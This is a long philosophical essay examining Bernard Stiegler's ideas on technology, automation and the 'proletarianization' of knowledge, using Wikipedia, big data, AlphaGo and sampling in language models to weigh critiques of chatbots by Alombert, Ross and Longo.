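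Every article also has a discussion page, where the editors had to give reasons, but they did not persuade each other. In early 2005 they held a vote, with separate questions for different periods of the city's history. They chose Danzig for the years from 1308 to 1945, which include Schopenhauer's birth, and Gdańsk for the time before and after. In many articles, the first mention was to give both names. They also exempted anyone restoring the agreed name from Wikipedia's usual daily limit on undoing other people's changes.

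The vote gave later editors a rule, even though it could not show that a name was correct. The arguments for and against the rule stayed on record for anyone who wanted to reopen the matter. Some participants probably also learned some history while arguing, such as that the Teutonic Knights seized the city in 1308. This is transindividuation on a small scale, and it explains why Alombert would later contrast Wikipedia with ChatGPT. But only a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's readers took part, and the rest were only potential writers, like Stiegler's reader of the alphabet.

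Stiegler himself pointed out that Wikipedia also relies on bots, programs that make edits automatically. One of them, ClueBot NG, removes vandalism, often before any reader has seen it. If somebody inserts an obscenity into the article on Schopenhauer, a bot can take it out, and the editors lose nothing by leaving that work to it. The dispute over Danzig was different because no rule existed until the editors made one. After that, a bot could have done much of the checking.

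However, the bots and similar tools protected the text partly by discouraging people who might have gone on to improve it. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues tried to explain why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. They found that experienced editors, helped by automated tools, were rejecting many well-meant edits by newcomers, who then left.

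### Platforms, links and second thoughts

Most people who post online do so on commercial platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Far more people now publish than ever worked in broadcasting, so in one sense Stiegler's prediction came true. Users can post almost anything, but the companies use software to determine who sees each post, and users have no say in how it ranks them. The companies make their money by selling users' attention to advertisers.

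This arrangement closely resembles the turbine. A platform's users supply the material that draws other users in, and their clicks supply the data that the company uses to improve its ranking. Like the water in the turbine, they do several jobs at once without controlling the design. So a medium can make its users part of how it works without giving them any of the power that speakers have over a language. Stiegler moved from the turbine to language as if they showed the same thing, but his hope for the internet depended on the example of language.

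Stiegler had revised his view by 2016. In a talk that year, he says that every new stage of grammatization begins by destroying knowledge, and that new forms of knowledge come later, if at all. He now thought that a new technique always does more harm than good without laws, education and other remedies. Ten years earlier, he had written that the internet *was* an associated milieu. Now he thought it could become one, but that people would have to build it, largely against the companies that ran the network. In the same talk, he still describes the digital network as a space of equals that could support an economy based on contribution.

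Stiegler proposed building a web designed for interpretation, which he called the hermeneutic web. Google's search engine ranks pages by calculation. He wanted communities of readers to annotate what they read, and search engines to take account of their annotations, including their disagreements. A search might then show that historians dispute a passage, rather than only that it is popular. His plan still used automation, combining the readers' own categories with the "semantic web", a scheme for labelling data so that computers can process it by meaning.

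His institute at the Centre Pompidou tried out parts of the idea. With its Polemic Tweet software, people attending a lecture could post comments and mark each one as agreement, disagreement, a question or a reference, and the program attached the comments to the matching moment in the recording. This extended the labelled link of 1991 from one reader to many. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard for annotations, the common format he had asked for. Specialist tools use it, but the makers of the main browsers did not build it in.

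Stiegler wanted universities to lead the annotating, which raises Béquet's complaint about the reading stations again. If only scholars annotate, most readers are still receiving what a few people produce. Opening annotation to everyone could let those with the most time or the strongest motives drown out the rest, as can happen on Wikipedia. Stiegler says little about how a community of annotators would deal with this.

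A second objection is that links can make reading harder. In *Cognitive Load in Hypertext Reading* (2007), Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre reviewed experiments comparing versions of hypertexts. They concluded that deciding whether to follow links, and coping with a busier page, generally made people read less well. Readers with little working memory and little knowledge of the subject usually suffered most. Some beginners benefited, provided the links followed a clear hierarchy that matched the subject. Limiting the choice of links helped, and so did showing each link's type, which Stiegler also recommended.

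The journalist Nicholas Carr emphasized such findings in *The Shallows* (2010), where he argued that the internet destroys the deep attention that books had made possible. Stiegler replied in his 2016 talk that Carr contradicts himself. Carr separates living memory from computer memory because they work so differently, but ink on paper also works nothing like a brain, and Carr credits it with creating deep attention. This is a good answer to the claim that electronic memory must weaken living memory, but it does not address the experiments, which measured how well people understood what they had just read. Those experiments also mostly tested people following links that other people had made, so they provide little evidence about a reader who makes her own, as Stiegler's scholar did. Such a reader would need time and training that most people on the web do not have.

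Three questions can sum up what Stiegler looked for in a medium, though he never listed them himself. The first is whether the people who receive something through it can also contribute. Television fails this test, and nearly everything online passes if any contribution counts. The test is harder to pass if people must also be able to change the medium's rules, as speakers can change a language. The editors who argued about Danzig did this when they changed what later editors could write, whereas someone who comments under a video only adds a message.

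## Automation and the loss of knowledge: Stiegler's argument from 2008 to 2020

The other two questions are whether people reabsorb what they hand over to a machine, and whether interpretation stays with people. Both come from Stiegler's later work on automation, in which he kept using two examples from 2008. In June, *Wired* published an article claiming that large databases had made scientific theories unnecessary. In October, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the US central bank for eighteen years, had to explain to Congress why he had not seen the crisis coming. Stiegler concluded that machines, which had long since taken over workers' knowledge, were now taking over that of experts. He made this argument most fully in *Automatic Society*, whose first volume appeared in French in 2015, and kept returning to the argument until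 his death in 2020.

### The worker, the consumer and the expert

In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler dates the three stages of proletarianization. Workers lost their skill to factory machines in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, radio and television took over much of private life, and consumers lost what he calls *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live. In the twenty-first, software that analyses data is taking over theoretical knowledge. Manche notes in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* that Stiegler thought these losses accumulate, so people now suffer all three.

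A 2010 manifesto by Ars Industrialis, which Hutnyk quotes in *Proletarianisation*, gives examples of the later stages. Television took over the job of keeping children "occupied", which had required some knowledge when adults did it. Intellectual workers now use information systems whose principles they cannot change, often because they do not know them. Suppose a loan officer types an applicant's income and debts into a program and gets back a score. Her predecessor judged applicants himself, sometimes badly, and learned from the loans that went wrong, but she learns only what the program recommends.

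Stiegler thought Greenspan was in the same position as her. *Author Spotlight*, an introduction to Stiegler's work for readers of the journal Management Learning, quotes his view that Greenspan "was proletarianized by the automation of financial decision-making" and that Greenspan's excuse was therefore partly genuine. This excuses Greenspan too easily. He told Congress that banks had fed their risk models with data from the previous two decades, mostly good years. People had chosen those data, and any of them could have asked what would happen in a bad year.

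The idea of a spreading loss comes from Marx and Engels. In *The Communist Manifesto* they predicted that shopkeepers, craftsmen and peasants would sink into the proletariat. As Hutnyk recounts, they argued that these groups had too little capital to compete with large industry and that new methods of production made their skills worthless. They wrote that "the proletariat is recruited from all classes of the population", which Dillet quotes at the start of his study of proletarianization. Stiegler kept the argument about skills and largely dropped the one about capital.

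Stiegler found the mechanism for this loss of knowledge in the "Fragment on Machines", a passage from Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858. Marx describes knowledge passing from workers into machinery, which leaves the workers only to tend the machines.

However, the engineers who designed power looms and the mechanics who repaired them had the knowledge built into the machines, and between them they came to know more about weaving machinery than any weaver had. Much of what Stiegler calls a loss is a transfer of knowledge from many people to a few. That can matter a great deal to those who lose the knowledge, even while the total stock grows.

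### "The End of Theory"

In the Wired article, *The End of Theory*, the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson (2008), starts from Google. Its search engine ranked pages by the links leading to them, without any account of why one page was better than another, and its translation software worked from patterns in existing texts. Anderson wrote that, given enough text, Google could translate Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German, without knowing the languages.

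Anderson expected science to go the same way. Scientists had always looked for a mechanism behind a correlation, because two things can vary together by chance. He thought that with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), they could stop looking: "Correlation is enough." His best example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and discovered thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about what they looked like or how they lived.

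All these examples depend on theory. Google's founders assumed that people link to pages they find useful. Venter could treat an unfamiliar sequence as a new species only because biologists had already worked out how DNA varies within and between species. The translation software relied on the work of human translators, and very few of them have translated Klingon into Farsi. Anderson also quoted Google's research director, Peter Norvig, as saying that scientists could increasingly succeed without models. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) quotes Norvig's response: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it."

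Stiegler opened *Automatic Society* with Anderson's article. He thought Anderson had correctly described what was happening but was wrong to welcome it. In a conversation with the art critic Colette Tron, published by Creative Disturbance, he returned to the example of translation that no longer needs linguists. Husserl had feared that scientists would forget the reasons behind their formulas, and Anderson was proposing that they could work without ever having such reasons.

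In a lecture at Durham, Stiegler (2015) argued that such a science could not last, because knowledge is an open system and closing an open system destroys it. Daniel Ross explains in his introduction to *The Neganthropocene* (Stiegler, 2018) that an open system survives by exchanging things with its surroundings, while a closed one eventually collapses. This could happen in translation. Software that learns from human translations can keep up with a language as long as translators go on working. If it put them all out of work, the language would keep changing, but the software would have no new translations to learn from. This is a reason to keep human translators, but not a reason to avoid the software.

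### Six people at a party

Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo answered Anderson with a mathematical argument that any large enough collection of data must contain regularities, even if the data come from coin tosses. Stiegler borrowed the term "anti-entropy" from Longo's work.

Their simplest illustration is a party with six guests. Among the six there will always be three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. One guest, Anna, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Say she knows Ben, Carla and David. If any two of them know each other, those two and Anna are three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, Ben, Carla and David are three mutual strangers. The same reasoning works if Anna has never met the three.

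A group of five guests does not always include three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. If the five sit at a round table and each knows only the two people beside him, there are neither. Any group of six must include at least one of these trios, but this doesn't tell us who the guests are or why they came.

The same thing happens with a series of observations. Suppose a shopkeeper notes each day whether sales went up or down, and the first eight days are down, up, up, down, down, up, up, down. No three evenly spaced days have the same result. But if sales fall on the ninth day, then days 1, 5 and 9 match, and if they rise, days 3, 6 and 9 do. Calude and Longo report that all 512 possible nine-day records contain three evenly spaced days with the same result, so a shopkeeper who searches the records for a rhythm is bound to find one. Theorems by Frank Ramsey and Bartel van der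 Waerden guarantee longer and more complicated patterns in larger collections.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it would also turn up in randomly generated data, and they conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. This conclusion is less well supported than the theorems. It relies on the fact that almost all possible strings of data are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But real databases are not picked at random from all possible ones. A century of tide tables reflects the pull of the moon, and counting possible strings does not show what share of the patterns in the tables is meaningless. Statisticians can also weed out accidental patterns by checking them against data they did not use to find them. The shopkeeper's rhythm, for example, would probably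 fail such a check over the next nine days.

The mathematics does refute Anderson's slogan, since finding a correlation is never enough by itself. Calude and Longo thought that searching large databases could enrich the scientific method without replacing it.

### Analysis and interpretation

Even a correlation that survives every check does not establish what causes it. Calude and Longo discuss a 1992 survey of 56,000 students in which those who reported drinking more also reported lower grades. That correlation is enough to predict grades, but a university that wants to improve them needs to know the cause. Alcohol may dull students' minds, hangovers may keep them from lectures, or students who are already failing may drink to forget it, in which case closing the campus bar would not help.

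Stiegler centred his argument on a similar distinction, which he put in Kant's terms. In his version, the understanding analyses things by breaking them down and sorting them into categories, and reason combines the results and decides what to make of them. (Kant gave the understanding much of the job of combining as well.) People can delegate analysis to a computer, because it can sort records and produce new ones from them. Interpretation means choosing between the possibilities that the records leave open, and Stiegler says that no set of records can do this, however automated. For him, to choose is to "disautomatize", or break with what has become automatic. He calls the result a bifurcation, a turn that nobody could have calculated from the system's earlier state.

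Put like this, the conclusion is true by definition. If choosing means breaking with automatism, an automatic system cannot choose, however good its answers are. The argument matters only if some important kind of work requires such a break.

Stiegler's best candidate for work that people cannot delegate to a machine is the invention of new categories. He distinguishes two ways in which a community certifies knowledge. In analytic certification, people check something against existing criteria, and they can sometimes leave this to a machine, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. Synthetic certification creates the criteria, and he says people can never delegate it because it is a process of interpretation.

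Pluto shows the difference between applying a rule and choosing one. In 2005 astronomers announced an object beyond Pluto that was about as large, and they had to decide whether to call it a planet. The following year the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto has not, so it became a "dwarf planet", a category that the same vote created. A program can now apply the rule, as a Wikipedia bot could apply the one about Danzig. But astronomers could not have worked out which rule to adopt by measuring Pluto, and some of them still reject the one adopted.

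But a program could have proposed that rule. Software can group objects by their similarities without anyone telling it what the groups are. Astronomers would still have had to adopt the grouping, and they might have done so after a good argument or simply because the program recommended it. The argument among astronomers matters to Stiegler because he does not think reason is contained in one person's head. Written records make disagreements between colleagues public, and new interpretations come from trying to settle them. Interpretation therefore also depends on tools, and people can stop interpreting even if no machine has learned to do it.

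### Four million times faster than a nerve

Stiegler also feared that automated analysis would bypass reason simply because it is fast. He repeatedly wrote that digital signals travel at 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of the speed of light and about four million times the speed of nerve impulses.

The arithmetic is right if a nerve impulse travels at 50 metres per second: 200,000,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000,000. That speed is a reasonable middle value. Human nerve fibres carry signals at about 1 to 120 metres per second, so the ratio could be anything from 1.7 million to 200 million.

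But this compares only signal speeds in optical fibre and in nerves. It does not show that computers think four million times faster than people, or that they think at all. Travel time also depends on distance. A signal takes about 29 milliseconds to travel the 5,800 kilometres from Paris to New York through optical fibre, while a nerve impulse moving at 50 metres per second takes 20 milliseconds to travel a metre from hand to brain. Radio signals travel at the full speed of light, and they had been in use for a century before the web without making theory obsolete.

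Stiegler's argument depends on how much time people have between a machine's result and the action that follows. In automated trading they may have none. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for regulators to discuss it. Afterwards regulators made the exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. This built a decision into the system that they could deliberate over before the next crash. Such advance judgement becomes more important when machines act too fast for people to judge in the moment.

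### Artificial stupidity

Stiegler (2018) applied these ideas to artificial intelligence in a lecture in Shanghai. He began by repeating his claim from the 1980s that all human intelligence is artificial. In his view, animals are also intelligent but cannot be stupid, since they can only fail and eventually die. People can be stupid because their intelligence depends on artefacts, which can also lead them to abandon what they know. He called this risk artificial stupidity.

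Much of the lecture is a reply to Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired. Kelly had argued that intelligence is not a ladder with humans near the top, and that machines will be better than people in some ways and worse in others, just as squirrels are better than people at remembering where they left thousands of acorns. Stiegler mostly agreed. He saw nothing alarming in a machine that outperforms people, because people make machines for that purpose, and a bow and arrow slower than a human being would be useless. But he objected that Kelly treated intelligence as a set of separate functions and overlooked the institutions and shared records through which people turn those functions into knowledge.

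He also distinguished the AI of 2018 from the project researchers began at Dartmouth College in the 1950s. The newer AI ran on networks connecting some three and a half billion people and used the traces they left. Stiegler compared these traces to the chemical trails ants lay for one another, and recalled that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had warned in 1948 of a "fascist ant-state". A person who always takes the top search result acts much as an ant does when it follows a trail that other ants have strengthened.

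One of his examples of a machine's limits is less convincing now. Software from IRCAM, the Paris music research institute he had once directed, sang the Queen of the Night's aria from Mozart's *The Magic Flute* with every note right, and the result was unbearable. He concluded that music needs imperfection. But programmers can add imperfection, and newer software learns it from recordings of singers.

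Stiegler said it would be entirely possible to use the analytical power of algorithms well if their designers structured data differently, so that the programs supported people's deliberation. He thought automation should "serve disautomatization", meaning that it should take over routine work so that people have more time and material for judgement.

In a talk called *Automatic Society*, Crogan explains why Stiegler did not see automation and independent thought as opposites. Most thinking relies on habits and ready-made ideas, and knowledge is the ability to interrupt them when it matters. Crogan, for example, is annoyed with students who arrive without having done the reading and repeat received opinions. But when he rereads a text he has taught for years, he sometimes finds that he had missed or misunderstood something, or that he no longer believes it, which means he too had been teaching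 from habit.

### Who decides what to automate

Stiegler's economics has drawn the most criticism. In the Durham lecture he said that automation was ending the system in which people earn wages and spend them on what industry produces. He proposed a "contributory income" that would pay people to develop and share what they know. He modelled it on the French scheme that supports performers and film workers between jobs. His institute began a ten-year experiment along these lines in Plaine Commune, a group of poor suburbs north of Paris.

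Manche, who traces these ideas to a tradition of Italian Marxism, argues that Stiegler accepted the threat to jobs uncritically. He relied on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which found that 47 per cent of American jobs could be automated within a decade or two. Manche replies that employment in the car industry grew after General Motors installed its first robot in 1961. The figures so far support her. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put US unemployment at 4.0 per cent, though hiring had stalled. But she also wrote in 2021 that self-driving vehicles were very unlikely to appear in our lifetimes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that one company's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Neither forecast settles Stiegler's main point,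 because people can keep their jobs and still lose the knowledge that went with them.

Manche's other, more fundamental objection is that Stiegler thought technical invention drove history and had little to say about profit. Stiegler dated the industrial revolution from the meeting of James Watt, who improved the steam engine, with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton. Manche answers that steam beat water power largely because it gave mill owners access to cheap labour. The same neglect of profit weakens Stiegler's account of office work. A bank considers cost when it decides whether to give its loan officer an hour a week to study the loans that failed. Without that hour she will not learn, even from a program that explains every score. Stiegler's remedy does not confront such employers. In Plaine Commune his colleagues worked with large companies, including Orange and Dassault Systèmes, and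 Manche concludes that Stiegler opposed the loss of knowledge rather than capitalism.

Hutnyk objects that Stiegler's concept makes nearly everyone a proletarian, so it is little help in describing differences of class or region. A banker who no longer understands the bank's models still has a salary and savings, whereas a data-entry clerk may have neither. Hutnyk also finds Stiegler alarmist about television, and remarks that people said the same things about comics in the 1930s. The charge of alarmism is fair for the middle stage, the loss of the knowledge of how to live, because Stiegler offers much less evidence for it than Marx had for the factory.

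### Entropy and neural networks

In his last decade Stiegler described nearly all of this in terms of entropy, which in physics is a measure of disorder. In the Durham lecture he calls industrial machinery entropic because it burns fossil fuels, standardizes work, and causes employees to lose knowledge. Using one word for all three makes different problems look like one. Physicists can calculate the entropy produced by burning fuel in joules per kelvin, but no such calculation exists for standardized work or lost knowledge, and a litre of diesel produces the same entropy whatever the driver knows.

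Stiegler wanted negentropy, the opposite of entropy, to become the measure of all economic value. He admitted that measuring it was a problem, since what looks like order from one angle looks like disorder from another. He answered that knowledge is how a group works out what counts as order in its field. That view is sensible, but it doesn't need the concept of entropy. "Diversity of knowledge" would express most of what he meant without suggesting that thermodynamics had proved it.

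A more serious difficulty is that Stiegler's description of algorithms fits neural networks less well than it fits conventional programs. In the Nanjing lectures, he describes algorithms as carrying out formalized instructions, without any experience of what they sort. The programmers of a tax calculator write down its categories and rules, but a neural network forms its own categories during training, and its developers often cannot say what they are.

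AlphaGo, which Stiegler gave as an example of automated understanding, was partly a neural network. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. The program had calculated that the chance of a human choosing that move was about one in ten thousand. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals later studied its play and changed their own. If a bifurcation is a turn that breaks with everyone's habits, then this move was one, and a machine produced it by calculation.

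Stiegler could have answered that AlphaGo did not choose its goal. The rules of go define winning, and the program searched for moves that made winning more likely. It could not have decided that a beautiful loss was worth more than a dull win, as a human player might. This is a good reply, but Stiegler would have had to concede that machines can find new and even surprising possibilities, and reserve for people only the choice of what makes one possibility better than another. Language models make even that position harder to defend, since anyone can ask them to suggest criteria too.

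Stiegler may have sensed that his account of computing needed revision. According to Biennale Warszawa, the last project he started called for rebuilding the theoretical foundations of computer science. He died in August 2020, two months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

### Three questions about a tool

From his writings as a whole, it is possible to reconstruct three questions to ask about a tool that takes over part of someone's thinking:

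- Can the people who receive something through it also contribute to it?
- Do its users take back in, by learning and practice, what they delegate to it?
- Does interpretation, including the choice of what counts as a good result, stay with people?

The question about contributing comes from Stiegler's account of associated milieus, the question about taking knowledge back in comes from his definition of proletarianization, and the question about interpretation comes from *Automatic Society*. The wording about what counts as a good result goes beyond what he wrote and is included because of cases like AlphaGo.

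The answers can differ for the same tool, and they depend on the people around it. The loan officer's program would do better on the first question if the bank let her report bad scores and corrected the program when she was right. It would do better on the second if it showed her which facts had lowered a score, and if she had time to find out what happened to the borrowers. On the third, the bank may give her the right to overrule the program, but she will not know when to overrule it if she has learned nothing about lending.

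## The case for classing language models as substitutes for thinking

Stiegler's translator Daniel Ross gave an online memorial lecture on 5 August 2023, three years to the day after Stiegler's death and eight months after ChatGPT became available. In *Too Soon / Too Late*, Ross (2023) declined to guess what Stiegler would have thought of ChatGPT, and compared three positions that other thinkers had taken.

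Catherine Malabou, a French philosopher who has written about the plasticity of the brain, used to think that only brains had this plasticity, but she came to see a "creative dimension" in machine learning, for example in programs that find new moves in go. Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, thought that ChatGPT does more than match patterns, because a learning machine uses its own results to improve how it decides. The philosopher Anne Alombert and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo held that these programs are still just machines, which "do not learn or invent".

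Ross sides with Alombert and Longo. If someone asks ChatGPT twice for a summary of Stiegler's philosophy in the style of Shakespeare, she gets two different texts. Ross points out that they differ because programmers built chance into the software. Without it, the same request to the same program would produce the same text. Stiegler's listener also hears a record differently the second time, but that is because the first hearing changed her, not because anyone added chance.

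Ross is right that the variation comes from chance, but chance does not rule out novelty. Biological evolution also starts from random changes, and Longo treats it as a model of how new things arise. The stronger part of the contrast is that the listener keeps what the first hearing gave her, whereas a language model's connection strengths stay the same from one conversation to the next until its developers train it again. Within a single conversation the contrast is weaker. If a user pastes the same poem twice, the second comment will usually differ from the first even without random sampling, because the model is now also processing its first comment.

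Ross's argument relies more on desire than on memory. Ross argues that people bring expectations to what they hear, and what they hear can change what they want, whereas a program receives data in a format somebody fixed in advance. This may well be true, but a program's lack of desire does not settle whether using it makes people worse at thinking, just as a calculator's lack of desire does not settle whether using one makes people worse at arithmetic.

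Anaïs Nony, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Stiegler, argues in *Proletarianization of the Mind* (2024) that the trouble with AI is a new kind of tertiary retention, not its ability to produce a poem. When someone writes a note, both the writer and the reader know what it records. When an app on someone's wrist records how they sleep, one machine collects data for another, and software may act on the data before the wearer knows what they show, which Nony calls pre-emption.

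Most of her examples are apps and tracking devices, and the idea fits them better than it fits language models, which learn largely from text that people wrote for others to read. But few of those writers expected a company to train a program on their work, and hardly any had a say in it, so their contribution to the model resembles the water's contribution to Guimbal's turbine.

### From memory to expression

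Alombert has made the fullest case against language models, in books and articles since 2023, including the book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity"). By stupidity she means a loss of meaning that people suffer together when insipid text crowds out everything else. She does not mean the programs are stupid, and she thinks asking whether they are intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing.

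Alombert begins with King Thamus, who expected writing to make the Egyptians lose their memory. Writing put memory into an outside object, and Alombert says that a chatbot does the same with expression, the work of putting something into words. Expressing oneself exercises memory, because people speak from what they have lived through, and imagination, because a writer has to picture somebody to address, even if that person does not exist. No two people have the same experiences or desires, so each has their own style. People who get a program to write for them exercise neither memory nor imagination, and Alombert expects them to lose the ability to express themselves.

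Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, argues that people's knowledge of how to write is now passing into a program and that they cannot take it back in. She calls this the proletarianization of expression. She recalls that Kant, in 1784, mocked people who relied on a book in place of their own understanding and saw no need to think as long as they could pay, and she updates his example to people who pay for a ChatGPT subscription.

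*Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a published conversation (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), includes a good example of what people may lose when a language model writes for them. Henri Verdier, formerly France's ambassador for digital affairs, overheard his twenty-year-old daughter calling a man a real bastard because he had written his break-up letter with ChatGPT. The letter may have been clearer and kinder than one he could have written alone, but to write it himself he would have had to imagine how the recipient would feel when reading it.

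People delegated expression long before chatbots. Politicians have speechwriters, and people who could not write used to pay a letter-writer in the market. But a speechwriter has memories and imagines an audience, so somebody has still done the thinking, even if the politician has learned nothing from it. When a chatbot writes the speech, perhaps nobody does that thinking. This makes Alombert's argument stronger for a culture as a whole than for any one user, who may already have had other people write her letters.

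For the individual, "lost" is too strong a word. A user who asks a chatbot for a letter to her insurance company gives up very little practice if she writes all day at work. Some users also take back what they delegate. A woman learning French can study the letter that the program corrected and write the next one alone, just as the neighbour with satellite navigation learned the town. In his conversation with Alombert, Verdier mentions students who load their course notes into a chatbot and get it to coach them for exams. Alombert agrees that teachers should encourage such active uses. How often people use chatbots this way, and how much skill they lose otherwise, are matters for experiment.

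The rest of her argument concerns culture. In her view, people renew the arts, the sciences, cooking and football by departing from the norm, and others may need decades to understand what they have done. She writes that language models compute the most probable expressions from averages of past ones and so eliminate these departures. People then publish the results online, where developers collect them to train new models, and each round makes the text more uniform.

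The essayist Philippe Lemoine, the third participant in the conversation, asked how predicting the next word differs from predicting a thunderstorm. Alombert replied that meteorologists do not produce the storm. A phone that predicts the next word also suggests it, and a user who accepts the suggestion makes the prediction come true. She added that a statistician can predict that nearly everyone will get up and go to work tomorrow, but not that one particular man will stay at home and change his life after a nightmare or a last quarrel with his boss. She fears there will be fewer such surprises if software keeps nudging people towards what is likely.

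### Do language models give only the most probable text?

Much of this argument depends on the claim that language models always produce what is most probable. To test this, suppose that only three words can follow "she hummed the", and that a model gives "tune" a probability of 0.6, "song" 0.3 and "anthem" 0.1.

If the program always took the most probable word, it would write "tune" every time. With ordinary sampling, it writes "anthem" one time in ten. Over twenty choices with the same odds, the chance that it takes the most probable word every time is 0.6 to the twentieth power, or about 1 in 27,000. All but the shortest texts produced by ordinary sampling therefore almost certainly contain some improbable choices.

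In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in a book that Alombert co-edited, Longo describes two ways in which developers add chance to a program's choice of words. In top-k sampling, the program chooses at random among the k most probable words. In top-p sampling, it chooses among the most probable words whose probabilities together pass a set threshold. Both methods exclude the least probable words. For example, if k is 2 or the threshold is 0.8, the program can write "tune" or "song" but never "anthem".

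Developers can also change the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1 again. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "anthem" now appears about one time in 46. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 2 brings the probabilities closer together, at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Alombert's claim that the programs eliminate rare expressions is therefore true under some settings and false under others.

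The same numbers show how her spiral could work. Suppose a new model learns only from text that an older one wrote at a temperature of 0.5. It starts with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 for the three words. If it also writes at 0.5, these become about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0007. In two rounds, the probability of "anthem" has fallen from one in ten to about one in 1,400. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't drift steadily this way, but a rare word may by chance be missing from the text that the new model learns from, and the model then can't recover it. The example is a worst case because it assumes that nobody adds new human writing. It also assumes that people publish whatever the program gives them, whereas many keep only what they like.

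"Average" is also misleading because the probabilities depend on the text so far. In Longo's example, "pizza" is more probable than "wood" after "Marie's favourite dish is". But if the previous sentence describes Marie as a termite, "wood" should be much more probable. A strange request makes strange text probable, which is why a chatbot can write a sea shanty about tax returns even if nobody has written one before.

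Training by reward takes chatbots even further from the average of past writing. The model produces many answers to the same request, human judges or checking programs score them, and an algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. Suppose "anthem" led to high scores, and training multiplied its weight by ten, from 0.1 to 1, while leaving the other two words at 0.6 and 0.3. The weights would then add up to 1.9, and dividing each by that total would raise the probability of "anthem" to about 0.53, compared with 0.32 and 0.16 for the others, making the least likely word the most likely.

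After such training, the probabilities depend on what the judges liked or the checking program accepted, and no longer estimate what a person would have written next. Unusual phrasing can become rarer than it was in the original text if the judges prefer familiar phrasing. But when training rewards correct answers, an odd method that works can become common, much as AlphaGo found a move that human players hardly ever made.

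Alombert comes close to this point when she notes that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, does not write like ChatGPT because the two companies trained their programs to suit different ideas of what is acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with her claim about averages, but it is a better argument for her worry about uniformity. Even if each answer is unlike anything on the web, a hundred million users may get answers in the same house style because one company chose the training rewards. No single user would notice, since she sees only her own answers, so researchers have to compare many people's texts to find out whether this is happening.

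Longo's deeper objection, which does not depend on sampling, is that a language model takes no risk when it produces something new. He compares its output to clouds and hurricanes, which constantly take new shapes without anyone calling them creative. A jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard takes a risk in front of her audience, and he thinks this risk is part of the invention. The astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the planets also took a risk, and he argues that no amount of data would have led them to do it. He is right that a program risks nothing, but a singer and a program could produce exactly the same melody, so the singer's courage cannot explain why the notes are good.

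His more specific claim about mathematics was wrong. He wrote that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, which prove a statement by assuming its opposite and showing that this leads to something impossible. Any current chatbot can write out the classic example, the proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2, and models have since found proofs that settle problems left open for decades.

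### ChatGPT and Wikipedia

Alombert does not reject all software that works with text, and her main example of a better kind is Wikipedia. She describes its articles as individual contributions that other editors have debated, checked and accepted under public rules. ChatGPT belongs to a private company that was worth more than 80 billion dollars about a year after the program's launch. ChatGPT's users type a prompt and get a response, but they can neither understand nor change how the program works.

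If a user tells ChatGPT that it has the date of a battle wrong, it will usually rewrite the passage, but the next person to ask may get the wrong date again. The company may choose to use the conversation to train a later model. A correction on Wikipedia reaches every later reader, and anyone who doubts it can look up who made it and why. Some companies, many of them Chinese, now let anyone download their models and retrain them. For users with the skill and the computers, this answers the complaint that they cannot change the program, but it does not give them a place to argue about what the program should write.

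Alombert thinks people can trust Wikipedia, despite its flaws, because of this public record. In the 2026 conversation she distinguishes disinformation from distrust. Disinformation can fool people only if they are willing to believe something. Once they know that any text may have come from a machine, they may stop believing accurate texts too, and then they can hardly exchange ideas. Many chatbots now link to the web pages they used, which helps if people wrote those pages and readers follow the links.

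Wikipedia fits Alombert's argument about expression much less well. Its rules forbid editors to publish their own ideas or discoveries and tell them to summarize existing sources in a neutral tone. Editors also tend to remove any distinctive style from each other's writing, so a finished article is about as impersonal as a chatbot's answer. They exercise their judgement mainly on the discussion pages, as they did over Danzig. The contrast between Wikipedia and chatbots therefore supports her point about deliberation, but hardly her point about individual voices.

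Her other example is Tournesol, a video recommendation website run by an association under the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. Members of the public rate videos on criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject. An algorithm then recommends videos based on those ratings instead of view counts. This approach is close to Stiegler's hermeneutic web.

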